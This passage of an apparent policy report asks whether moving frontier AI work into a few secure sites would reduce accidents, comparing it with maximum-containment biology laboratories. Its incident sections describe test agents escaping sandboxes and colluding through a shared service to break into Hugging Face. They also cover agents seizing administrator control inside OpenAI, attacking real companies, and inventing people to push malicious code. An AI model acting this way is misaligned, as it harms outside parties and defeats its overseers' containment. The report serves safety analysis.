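# Does concentrating frontier AI work in a few secure sites reduce accidents?

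## What would be concentrated, and why biology laboratories are the comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including those built but not released. In 2026 a few competing companies do most of the work on these systems. Some proposals would move it into one or a few heavily guarded facilities. Supporters give several reasons, including preventing theft by foreign states. They usually also argue that the move would reduce accidents, because a dangerous system is less likely to escape from a facility designed to contain it.

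Biologists already do something similar when they study the deadliest pathogens in maximum-containment laboratories, which are few, guarded and subject to inspection. Part of the record of these laboratories' failures is public, while AI has no comparable record of what happens when people confine dangerous work to special buildings.

The idea of doing this for AI is at least three years old, but it became a subject of ordinary politics in 2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces the change to early that year, when the US Department of War clashed with the AI company Anthropic over military use of AI. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying "it might be better if building AGI were a government project" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all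 intellectual work). Then AI agents broke out of their test environments, and Richards and Arrington (2026) argued for independent oversight in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*. In late July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) proposed domestic rules for doing so in *How to pace the US frontier*. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* concedes that no single lab should decide the pace, and lists secure computing among the federal resources that no company can replicate.

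### How frontier AI is built, and where

A frontier AI model is stored as a file of model weights, the numbers it learned during training. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run or copy the model.

To produce the file, a developer feeds huge quantities of text, images and computer code through many thousands of specialised chips working together. For weeks or months, software adjusts the numbers after each batch to improve the model's predictions. The developer then gives the model tasks, such as repairing a program, and reinforces behaviour that scores well. Staff test the model along the way, use it inside the company, often for AI research, and eventually sell access to it. Running a finished model is called inference.

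The hazards start well before a model is released. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that a thief could take the weights of a model that only the company's staff use, and that a sufficiently capable model might copy its weights off the company's machines before training finishes. A proposal to secure "frontier AI work" therefore has to cover experiments, training, testing and internal use as well as release.

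At the end of 2026, the companies with the strongest models are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers, and developers of open models whose weights anyone can download, are only a few months behind, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). Concentrating only American work would leave those competitors outside the secure sites. Cost keeps the leading group small. Anthropic (2026) suggested that a federal law cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

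The people and the machines are mostly in different places. Researchers work in offices or at home and send instructions over a network to chips in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers and cooling equipment. The data centres often belong to cloud companies that rent them out. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, observed that almost all AI companies partner with a cloud provider.

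Physics and cost already favour concentrating training in one place. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the largest run possible by 2030 would draw five gigawatts, the demand of a city of a million people. Developers keep the data centres for one run close together because distance slows training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when its developers spread the job over separate locations. The case for one big training site depends on these constraints, and Belfield acknowledges that more efficient algorithms, or better ways of training at a distance, would make the whole scheme much less compelling. Inference doesn't need to be concentrated in the same way, since a company with many customers runs copies of the same weights in many buildings at once.

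A plan for "one site" could mean gathering the training computers, the copies of the weights, or the staff. Hausenloy and colleagues, who want a single facility, accept that the staff need not move, since AI research works well remotely. This differs greatly from virology, where the person doing the experiment has to be in the building with the virus.

### What a maximum-containment laboratory does

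Biologists match their precautions to the pathogen on a scale of four biosafety levels. Level 1 covers microbes that do not cause disease in healthy adults and requires only standard laboratory practice. Level 2 covers moderate hazards and adds protective clothing and ventilated cabinets. Level 3 covers agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled, so the laboratory restricts entry, controls its airflow and keeps its workers under medical surveillance. Level 4, or BSL-4, covers agents that are often fatal and lack vaccines or treatments, such as Marburg virus. Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 are called "high-containment", and those at level 4 are also called "maximum-containment". US law separately lists "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that only registered and inspected laboratories may hold.

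BSL-4 laboratories come in two designs. In a suit laboratory, workers wear full-body suits with their own air supply and enter through an airlock whose inner door stays locked until the outer one has closed. Each suit is kept at a higher pressure than the room, so air blows outwards if the fabric tears. In a cabinet laboratory, the pathogen stays inside a sealed box and workers reach in through heavy gloves fixed to its front. Both designs keep the air pressure in the room below that outside, so a leak in the wall draws air in. Exhaust air passes through fine filters, heat or chemicals sterilise waste water before it reaches a drain, and solid waste leaves through an autoclave, a pressurised steam chamber built into the wall with a door on each side. Workers leaving a suit laboratory take a chemical shower in their suits, then undress and take an ordinary one. Designers include all these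 layers because they assume that any of them will sometimes fail.

Nearly all of this engineering deals with air, water, surfaces and skin, because that is how pathogens leave. Model weights leave over a network connection or on a storage device, so the nearest equivalent of the airlock is the air gap, a deliberate disconnection from outside networks. Several of the proposals include one.

Biology laboratories are the comparison here because preventing accidents is a problem of containment. A pathogen and a file of model weights are both small, easy to multiply once outside, and used daily by skilled people who need access to do their jobs. Nuclear weapons are a more popular analogy. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) notes that analysts have likened AI to at least fifty things, and that the bomb appears to have become the dominant comparison. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright,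 has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". But people mostly use the nuclear comparison to consider who should hold a technology and how to stop it spreading.

Policy writers have also borrowed directly from biology. You On AI Field Guide's *Biosafety Levels* describes the four-level biosafety scale as the direct model for the "AI Safety Levels" by which some developers grade their precautions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) proposed tiers that mirror the designations of biological laboratories. The top tier would be reserved for the machine-learning counterpart of "gain of function" research, which gives a pathogen new abilities. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy document, would have government agencies write AI hazard levels modeled partly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety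 levels.

Some people who compare AI with biology assume that biological containment works. Richardson, writing on a personal website, argues that containing something dangerous is a problem "we've already solved", for biology if not for AI. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), by the virologist Angela Rasmussen, satirically retells the AI breakouts of 2026 as virus leaks from rival laboratories, to argue that no one would let virologists carry on as AI companies do. Virology does have regulators at institutional, local, federal and sometimes international level, and frontier AI has little to match them. But we need counts of accidents, as well as a list of rules, to know how often people break the rules or equipment fails under them.

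### Accidents, near misses and insiders

In this report, an accident is an unintended event in which a hazard harms someone or gets past a barrier meant to contain it. If an AI agent leaves its test environment and reaches the company's main network, that is an accident even if the agent does nothing there. It is still an accident if the agent was in some sense trying to get out, because its developers did not intend it to.

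A near miss is an event in which some barriers fail but others, or luck, prevent harm. For example, a needle might pierce a worker's outer glove but stop at the inner one. Near misses matter because they're far more common than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses, provided someone reports them.

Insider risk is the chance that a person with authorised access causes harm, by intent or by carelessness. It covers both an engineer who sells a copy of the weights and one who leaves a password in a shared document, but only the second is an accident. People in this debate can easily miss the distinction because much of what proposals list under "security" is aimed at spies and thieves. Measures such as posting guards at the gate do little to prevent accidents such as a misconfigured server.

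Normalization of deviance is the process by which people come to accept breaches of a safety rule because nothing bad has yet followed. For example, a technician skips a check on a busy day and nothing goes wrong, and after a year nobody in the room remembers the check. Safety culture is the set of shared habits that determine whether people follow safety rules, report errors and stop work when something looks wrong. It is the least tangible item here, and the one a new building is least certain to provide.

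### Organisations, sites and security

Proposals to centralise AI run together three changes that a government could make separately.

Concentrating frontier AI work could mean reducing the number of organisations that do it. A single project, in which one organisation develops frontier AI instead of several, would do this even if it operated in twenty data centres. It could also mean site concentration, which is reducing the number of physical facilities doing the same kind of work. Five rival companies could do this without merging, by renting halls on one guarded campus. Or it could mean tightening security at each site without changing the number of organisations or sites.

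A common yardstick for security is the five levels of protection for model weights defined by the research organisation RAND, the top two of which are meant to hold off determined states. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met even level 3, so none could be expected to stop criminal syndicates or disloyal staff. Raising a site to the top levels would require windowless rooms, a ban on personal devices, intrusive vetting of staff and restrictions on their travel. Belfield thinks companies would not do this unless their competitors had to do it too. They could, however, do it at separate sites. As a modest step towards better security, the policy group IFP recommends writing guidelines for protecting weights and prototyping them in one government facility.

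The three changes could affect accidents differently. Tighter barriers might stop some escapes at any site. Having fewer sites leaves fewer places where something can go wrong, but puts more work, and perhaps more people, in each. Having fewer organisations would reduce the pressure to rush, but would also leave fewer outsiders able to notice a mistake. Proposals often shift from one change to another, although an argument for one is not an argument for the others.

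### What the proposals claim

MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in 2023, goes furthest on all three. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and it would work in one facility, disconnected from the internet, with biometric locks, patrols, compartmentalised teams and monitoring of the scientists' private lives. They claim it would operate while "significantly reducing the possibility of misaligned, rogue, breakout, or runaway outcomes". They argue that auditing a finished system comes too late, because a system can become dangerous during training, so overseers must watch training constantly and be able to abort it. They conclude that development has to take place in a single centralised facility and be banned everywhere else.

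The last step does not follow, because constant oversight requires access to every training run, and inspectors could have that at five sites as well as at one, though at greater expense. Hausenloy and colleagues partly concede this by allowing that a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories might serve instead, with some loss of security and control. They also offer no accident data. Their precedents are the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, an agreement that eased access to medicines, and the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The first two did not involve containing hazardous work. The third concerns leaks of information, and it is a strange choice even for that, since Klaus Fuchs and others passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union.

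The Foundation for American Innovation's proposal has the most direct mechanism. Government-owned data centres would have an air gap, so that future AIs would be "unable to escape onto the open internet", and companies could conduct the riskiest training runs only there. This resembles the containment in a BSL-4 laboratory. But the proposal cites no evidence that an air gap would hold against a very capable system, and it would also increase the amount of dangerous work. The government would build models well beyond what companies find economical, including some that it had reason to think dangerous, and researchers would deliberately train AIs to behave badly in order to study them. The essay accepts some risk of creating a superintelligence in the process. Combining stronger containment with more hazardous experiments could lower or raise the total risk, and the essay does not estimate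 which.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would buy the best chips first and gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects. It "would likely be safer and less prone to misuse", Belfield argues, because training runs would take place at one cluster and several governments would be involved in decisions. Most of the supporting argument is about the governments: a joint project has to share evidence and consult, so a single leader is less likely to take a reckless decision, and a clear lead over rivals leaves time for testing. Very little of it is about the cluster, which mainly helps with efficiency, secrecy and verification. Belfield also ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven properties. The allied project comes first for safety, second to the national project for security, and last for feasibility. These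 rankings are Belfield's judgement, offered as a contribution to a debate, and are not based on accident figures.

Under this plan, the partnership might send the trained weights to a licensed body in each member country, much as a central enrichment plant ships uranium fuel to power stations. Training would then happen in one place, but the weights, which could be stolen or misused, would be held in a dozen.

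A draft treaty against the development of superintelligence would concentrate AI chips so that inspectors can count them. One article would require every cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, and the great majority of the world's AI chips to be kept in monitored facilities. Inspectors can check that nobody is training a forbidden model only if they know where the chips are. Large data centres would stay where they are, in private hands, and only small clusters might have to move. The notes to the article add that concentrating the chips might become unnecessary once they can report on their own use, which could take two to five years of development. If the treaty prevented accidents, it would do so by stopping the dangerous work. The case for it does not include any claim that monitored buildings have fewer accidents than unmonitored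 ones.

Hastings-Woodhouse analyses a single project under the direct control of the US government and takes no position on whether to create one. The report treats centralisation as a risk that needs managing, because a careless project "may do more damage to national security than the status quo". It therefore sets out seven safety features, among them a board of technical experts with the power to block a training run, formal pause rules, protected channels for dissent and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage. These draw on interviews with specialists and on precedents from elsewhere in government. For example, when US intelligence agencies set up a dedicated system for urgent warnings, the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House fell within a year from nine and a half hours to under one. That is decent evidence that an organisation can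 be designed to pass on bad news faster. It has no bearing on how many sites the organisation should have, and most of the seven features would work just as well inside a private company.

A single project can also deliberately spread its hardware across several sites. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a note from a research organisation, describes a hypothetical coalition with a monopoly on AGI whose data centres are spread over the member countries, half of them in the United States. Each founding member could shut the data centres down, and each would hold only part of the encrypted weights. The note says a monopoly would probably find it easier to secure the weights, but this is a judgement without data behind it. Spreading the hardware is meant to keep any one country from taking control. It might also limit the damage from a fault at one location, though it leaves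 more locations to guard.

The calls for nationalization in 2026 are mostly about ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, wants the public to share in control and profits. Schneier's co-author is a different Sanders, Nathan, who proposes that if the markets reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should turn them into public agencies resembling the national laboratories, with their computing under local or regional ownership like a water utility. That could well mean more sites. He and Schneier promise democratic oversight and more open models, but make no claim about accident rates. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs, but argues for seizing it on grounds of sovereignty. Although danger is central to the rhetoric, a change of owner would not by itself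 change the barriers between a model and the outside world.

Domestic pacing would keep the companies separate and leave their sites as they are. Lifland and colleagues offer four options: a temporary pause on improving frontier models; a rule that companies use, for instance, 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research; a ban on automating AI research with recently trained models, perhaps any that finished training in the past nine months; and a ceiling on the risk that outside assessors find acceptable. They want to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and they describe the proposals, which took them most of a week, as tentative. They have no more accident data than anyone else, but their plan is a useful comparison because it targets much the same risk as MAGIC and, unlike MAGIC, doesn't concentrate anything.

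| Proposal | Organisations | Physical sites | Security at each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues | One in the world | One, or a network of fewer than ten | Offline, guarded, staff under monitoring |
| Secure data centres, from the Foundation for American Innovation | Existing companies, under a joint project | Government sites for the riskiest training | Air gap, highest security |
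| Allied partnership, from Belfield | Eventually one among the allies | One training cluster; weights may go to each member | US security agencies in charge |
| Draft treaty article on chips | No set number | Small clusters may merge; large ones stay | Monitoring of chip use |
| Government project, as analysed by Hastings-Woodhouse | One in the United States | Not part of the definition | Government protection |
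| International project, from Forethought | One for the coalition | Spread over member countries | Split weights, shutdown switches |
| Public agencies, from Schneier and Sanders | Two companies change owner | Local and regional computing | No change proposed |
| Domestic pacing, from Lifland and colleagues | No change | No change | Auditors inside companies |

### The case against central control

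Opponents of central control mainly argue that it would stifle competition and replace it with political judgement. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats markets as a process of discovery in which many firms try many ideas and the failures show which ones work. Under government ownership, officials would have to pick the firms and the technical approaches in advance. R Street would prefer broad taxes or general regulation.

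Although this sounds like an argument about prosperity, part of it also applies to safety. Nobody yet knows which methods will keep very capable AI under control, and a single project might choose the wrong one. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a diversity of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a central facility. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that rivals also have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research, if only to look more responsible. It also says it is unclear whether a single project would be more secure. There would be fewer security systems to break into and more money to spend on them, but the project would be a more valuable target and so attract more serious attacks, and if it were large enough, it might employ more people in more buildings than the separate projects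 would have. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that focusing on locking up the models diverts money and attention from strengthening the computer systems that AI might be used to attack.

Many critics have a different fear, that whoever ran the single project could dominate everyone else. This objection is separate from accident risk, because a project could have an excellent accident record and still endanger democracy. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralising Western AGI development would do more harm than good. Its reason is the concentration of power, so its conclusion leaves open whether centralising would reduce accidents.

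## Which AI accidents a secure site could prevent

Whether a secure site would reduce AI accidents depends first on where the accidents happen. Someone can steal or leak the model weights. An AI agent, which is a model that works through long tasks by itself and takes actions on a computer, can reach outside systems while its developer is still training or testing it. An agent can also do damage inside the developer's own network, and a model can cause harm after it is released to users. A strong outer barrier might stop a thief or keep an agent from reaching outside systems, but it does little to prevent damage inside the network and nothing to prevent harm from a model that has already been released.

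We know most about accidents in which agents reach outside systems, because OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government all disclosed cases between July 21 and August 4, 2026. These cases came from cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into a practice target and the testers switch off some of the usual safeguards to see what the model can do, so they are a poor guide to how often agents reach outside systems in ordinary work.

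### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents needed to install software, so the sandboxes could reach a shared package service, which had internet access. Agents used the service to leave messages for one another and exploited flaws in it to get online. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

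The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given a task that was impossible to solve. These agents had already worked out the secret answers they needed, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI could remove non-public information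 from the report, and that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools that often made mistakes.

The organisational causes are more ordinary. In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not hear about it. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. By July 5 the agents had overloaded the package service until it failed, and OpenAI found that they had taken administrator control of it. The company took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had not extended its usual monitoring to these tests.

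Doing the work at fewer sites would not have helped. The agents all belonged to one company, and they could pool their efforts only because so many of them shared one service. If five companies moved their tests onto one campus, even more agents might share a service, unless the designers kept the companies' systems apart.

Cutting the network connection would very probably have protected Hugging Face from OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the company concluded that this was not enough when agents could reach other services that had it. At an air-gapped site, staff would carry software in. The agents might still have taken over the package service, but it would have had no internet connection for them to use.

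Stricter procedures could also have worked, and earlier. If OpenAI had required every such test to stop until someone had fully explained the June 27 alarm, it might have found the message board before the attack on Hugging Face began. Following that rule takes some time but doesn't require a new building.

### Tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

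Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three companies, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

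Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. In September, it reported that it had then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no others as serious. That suggests such accidents are rare, although the scan could miss an agent that left no recognisable signs that it was online.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it thought the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued the task recklessly. Both accounts can be true, since a better-behaved model would have stopped, and Anthropic still believes that isolating the test machines as intended would have prevented all of the incidents.

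Cutting the connection would therefore have prevented all four incidents, and so would checking that it had been cut. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and does the same itself. Having fewer organisations might have helped a little, since the mistake arose between two companies. But Anthropic uses outside testers partly because they are independent, and a single project that ran all its own tests would lose that independence.

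The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately left internet access on during its tests because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between July 25 and July 28. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alarm.

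This was a near miss, and the last barrier was one volunteer's suspicion. An air gap would have prevented it but made the test less realistic. AISI is public, specialised and concerned with safety, so it is much the kind of body that supporters of a secure site would put in charge. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Staff at a national secure site would face the same requests for exceptions, often from colleagues with good reasons.

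A smaller incident in April shows how hard it can be to classify these events. The Next Web (2026) reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview got out of a sandbox, emailed a researcher and posted on public channels unprompted. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) adds that the testers had told the model to try to escape. The escape was therefore intended, and only the public posts were an accident. Without a connection to outside networks, the model could still have escaped the sandbox, but it could not have posted anything.

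### Damage inside the developer's network

On July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents in OpenAI's tests took control of the machine running their sandbox and moved into connected systems. In a separate test that day, agents running on a different unreleased model found secret keys and software that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used these to make themselves administrators again, gained full control of a research cluster and obtained credentials for several of the company's cloud services. They also created connections that may have exposed part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products. These events set off the alarm that led the company to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

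A fence or an air gap around the site would not have prevented this, because nearly all of it happened inside. An air gap would have helped with the new connections, though. The boundary of OpenAI's research network consisted of software settings, which an agent with administrator rights can change, but such an agent cannot plug in a cable to cross an air gap. To limit the rest of the damage, OpenAI would have needed stronger divisions within the network, so that control of one service did not lead to control of the next, and a proper cleanup after the earlier break-ins. Concentrating work in a few sites provides neither, and it makes the divisions more important because more work sits behind the same outer boundary.

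Testing a network does not guarantee that it will contain AI agents. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, but the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. The case for physical isolation rests on the difference between having no network connection and having a well-configured firewall.

### Leaks of weights, and RAND's security levels

Much the same barriers protect against careless leaks of model weights as against deliberate theft. RAND (2024) reported that the weights of one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked irreversibly. People can also gain access to a model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026, members of a private online forum reportedly accessed Claude Mythos Preview through a system meant for Anthropic's contractors, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced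 Mythos AI model*. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 large technology firms. A guarded data centre does not prevent this kind of leak as long as outside firms need access to the model.

RAND defines each of its five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably keep out, and each level includes everything the lower levels require.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
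|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals, but not insiders | All copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Locked or guarded data centres, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four layers |
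| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

Even level 2 involves a kind of concentration, since it gathers the copies of the weights onto fewer systems. This is sensible and fairly cheap. In *Security*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, a speaker says that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold weights. A company can gather its copies without moving its staff or merging with another company.

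RAND based the levels on the judgement of experts, 32 of whom it interviewed, and not on records of which defences had worked. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 not yet achievable.

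A cross-industry task force hopes to make SL5 security possible by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with a budget of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years. The developer's whole research network would be air-gapped. Within it, the weights would be kept in "enclaves" with a physical limit on how much data could leave, and staff would have to carry anything larger out on encrypted storage devices.

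The draft allows the isolated network to cover several data centres and offices, joined by encrypted links, provided that each enclave stays within one building. But training one model at several sites means sending large amounts of data between them, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that the limit may make this infeasible. A developer following the standard might therefore have to do each training run in one building, though different runs and different companies could use different buildings.

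Two gaps matter for accidents. First, the draft says that a misaligned model might sabotage research or copy itself out, but leaves measures aimed specifically at this to later versions. Many defences against spies would help, but the July 19 events took place inside the outer boundary, where agents do their experiments. Second, an air gap has to be opened regularly to let in data and software. Thiergart and colleagues want staff to quarantine and screen incoming data, but they concede that nobody can yet reliably detect material planted by a sophisticated attacker.

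The computers that run the model are another weak point because they must use the weights in usable form. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that current protections for weights in use were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It recommends developing a tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and do all the computing inside, with only a very narrow channel for questions and answers. If such a device worked, the hardware would provide much of the security wherever it was located, so the number of sites would matter less.

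### What isolation costs

More than a billion people use AI, and they reach it over the internet. A developer can keep a model on an isolated network while training and testing it, but has to connect some copy to the outside world to sell it. RAND's level 5 allows for this by exempting weights in production use from the requirement for complete network isolation, and RAND called for more research into how a company could serve customers at that level.

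RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes isolated data centres that run finished models and use devices that let data pass in only one direction. It argues that developers could build them now with proven technology, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other uses, presumably including public chatbots that search the web.

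A secure site would mainly cover the period before release, so its value depends on how long that period lasts and what happens during it. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable use of frontier models to shift towards automated research inside the companies. If developers kept their strongest models in-house for a year, a secure site would cover much more of the danger than if they released each one within weeks.

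After release, the barriers are the safeguards that come with the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and instructions to stay within its task. When OpenAI repeated its hacking test using the instructions and tools that come with ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some conditions. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a model on general sale, would have blocked its three main incidents. The developers ran these checks themselves, after the event, and knew what they were looking for. Still, the public versions had protections that the versions under test lacked, which is the reverse of what a biologist would expect, since in biology the strictest precautions are inside the laboratory.

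Developers can also tighten security at their existing sites without a full air gap. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold, at what it called significant cost. These measures were expensive, but neither company had to merge with a rival or move to a new campus.

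### Where the comparison with pathogens breaks down

Nobody can recall a model's weights once copies are in circulation, whereas an outbreak that starts in a laboratory may die out, or health workers may stop it. But frontier weights take up terabytes, so RAND expected unauthorised copying to be easier to notice or prevent, and limits on outgoing data make use of this. Laboratories have no equivalent safeguard against a virus, since an invisible droplet can be enough to spread it.

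Know-how is even harder to contain than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods for building better models are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some can leak in a brief conversation. A site has much less control over what people remember than over the storage devices they carry out. A rival who learned these methods would still need computers and data, but might need far less of both.

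The most important difference between AI agents and viruses is that agents act with purpose. A virus escapes when equipment fails or a worker makes a mistake. It doesn't look for the weakest point, so engineers can add barriers and hope they won't all fail at once. The agents in OpenAI's tests searched for weaknesses for days. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that looked hardest for another way were therefore mostly the ones with no legitimate way to succeed.

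Running many agents makes an escape more likely. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out. If a thousand agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. Once the successful agent can leave notes for the others, they no longer have to rely on chance. The designer of an AI site therefore has to plan not only for leaks, as a biosafety engineer does, but also for something more like a dishonest member of staff.

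Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and the OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test, so the agents did not necessarily want freedom. But a barrier still has to stop agents that search for a way past it, whatever their reason for searching.

Virologists in BSL-4 laboratories also never intend to release the viruses they study, whereas AI developers build models to release them or at least sell access to them. A company that never did either would have no product, so managers at a secure site would be under constant pressure to approve releases. The decision to release a model would therefore matter at least as much as the site's containment measures.

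Finally, a guarded site cannot prevent accidents with open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by a few months. RAND observed that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published the weights. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. A secure site can therefore provide some months to prepare for any given level of ability, and governments would have to deal with the open models in some other way.

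### What carries over from biology

The human side of laboratory containment applies much better to AI. Most of the organisational causes of the 2026 incidents would be familiar in any hazardous workplace. Two companies each misunderstood what the other had set up. Staff saw a warning and did not pass it to the people who needed it. AISI kept to a decision about risk after the facts behind it had changed. People in a maximum-containment laboratory have to avoid the same mistakes, which neither an airlock nor an air gap prevents.

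Laboratory procedures carry over to AI work because someone has to check that a barrier is working. Anthropic's new rule to verify the isolation before each test serves the same purpose as checking the air pressure before entering a laboratory. After July, OpenAI set a rule that responders should pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that a most-severe alert is false. Any laboratory needs similarly clear rules about who may stop an experiment and on what evidence.

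Both need maintenance because barriers decay. OpenAI notes that security gaps often appear by accident, through human error or several unrelated changes over days or weeks. On July 19 its agents exploited a publicly known flaw and used keys left over from earlier break-ins. Those keys are the closest parallel in these incidents to a room that nobody had properly decontaminated. In the same spring that it strengthened its security, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month to repair them, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Some of the faulty tasks had stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

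A secure site would also still need oversight, because an organisation can fail to notice its own accidents. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI did not connect this to its own agents until July 20. Anthropic found its incidents only when another company's disclosure prompted it to look. An air-gapped site should harm fewer outsiders, but fewer outsiders would be able to notice that something had gone wrong, so its own staff and inspectors would have to find failures like the one Hugging Face found for OpenAI.

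## How often accidents happen in maximum-containment laboratories

Based on public records, a BSL-4 laboratory would have about one staff infection every 240 years of operation. These records are so limited that the true rate could be anywhere from one every 70 years to one every 2,000, and it would be higher if laboratories have not disclosed some infections. Using these laboratories as a model for secure AI sites therefore means relying on a safety record that nobody has properly measured.

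### How to build an accident rate

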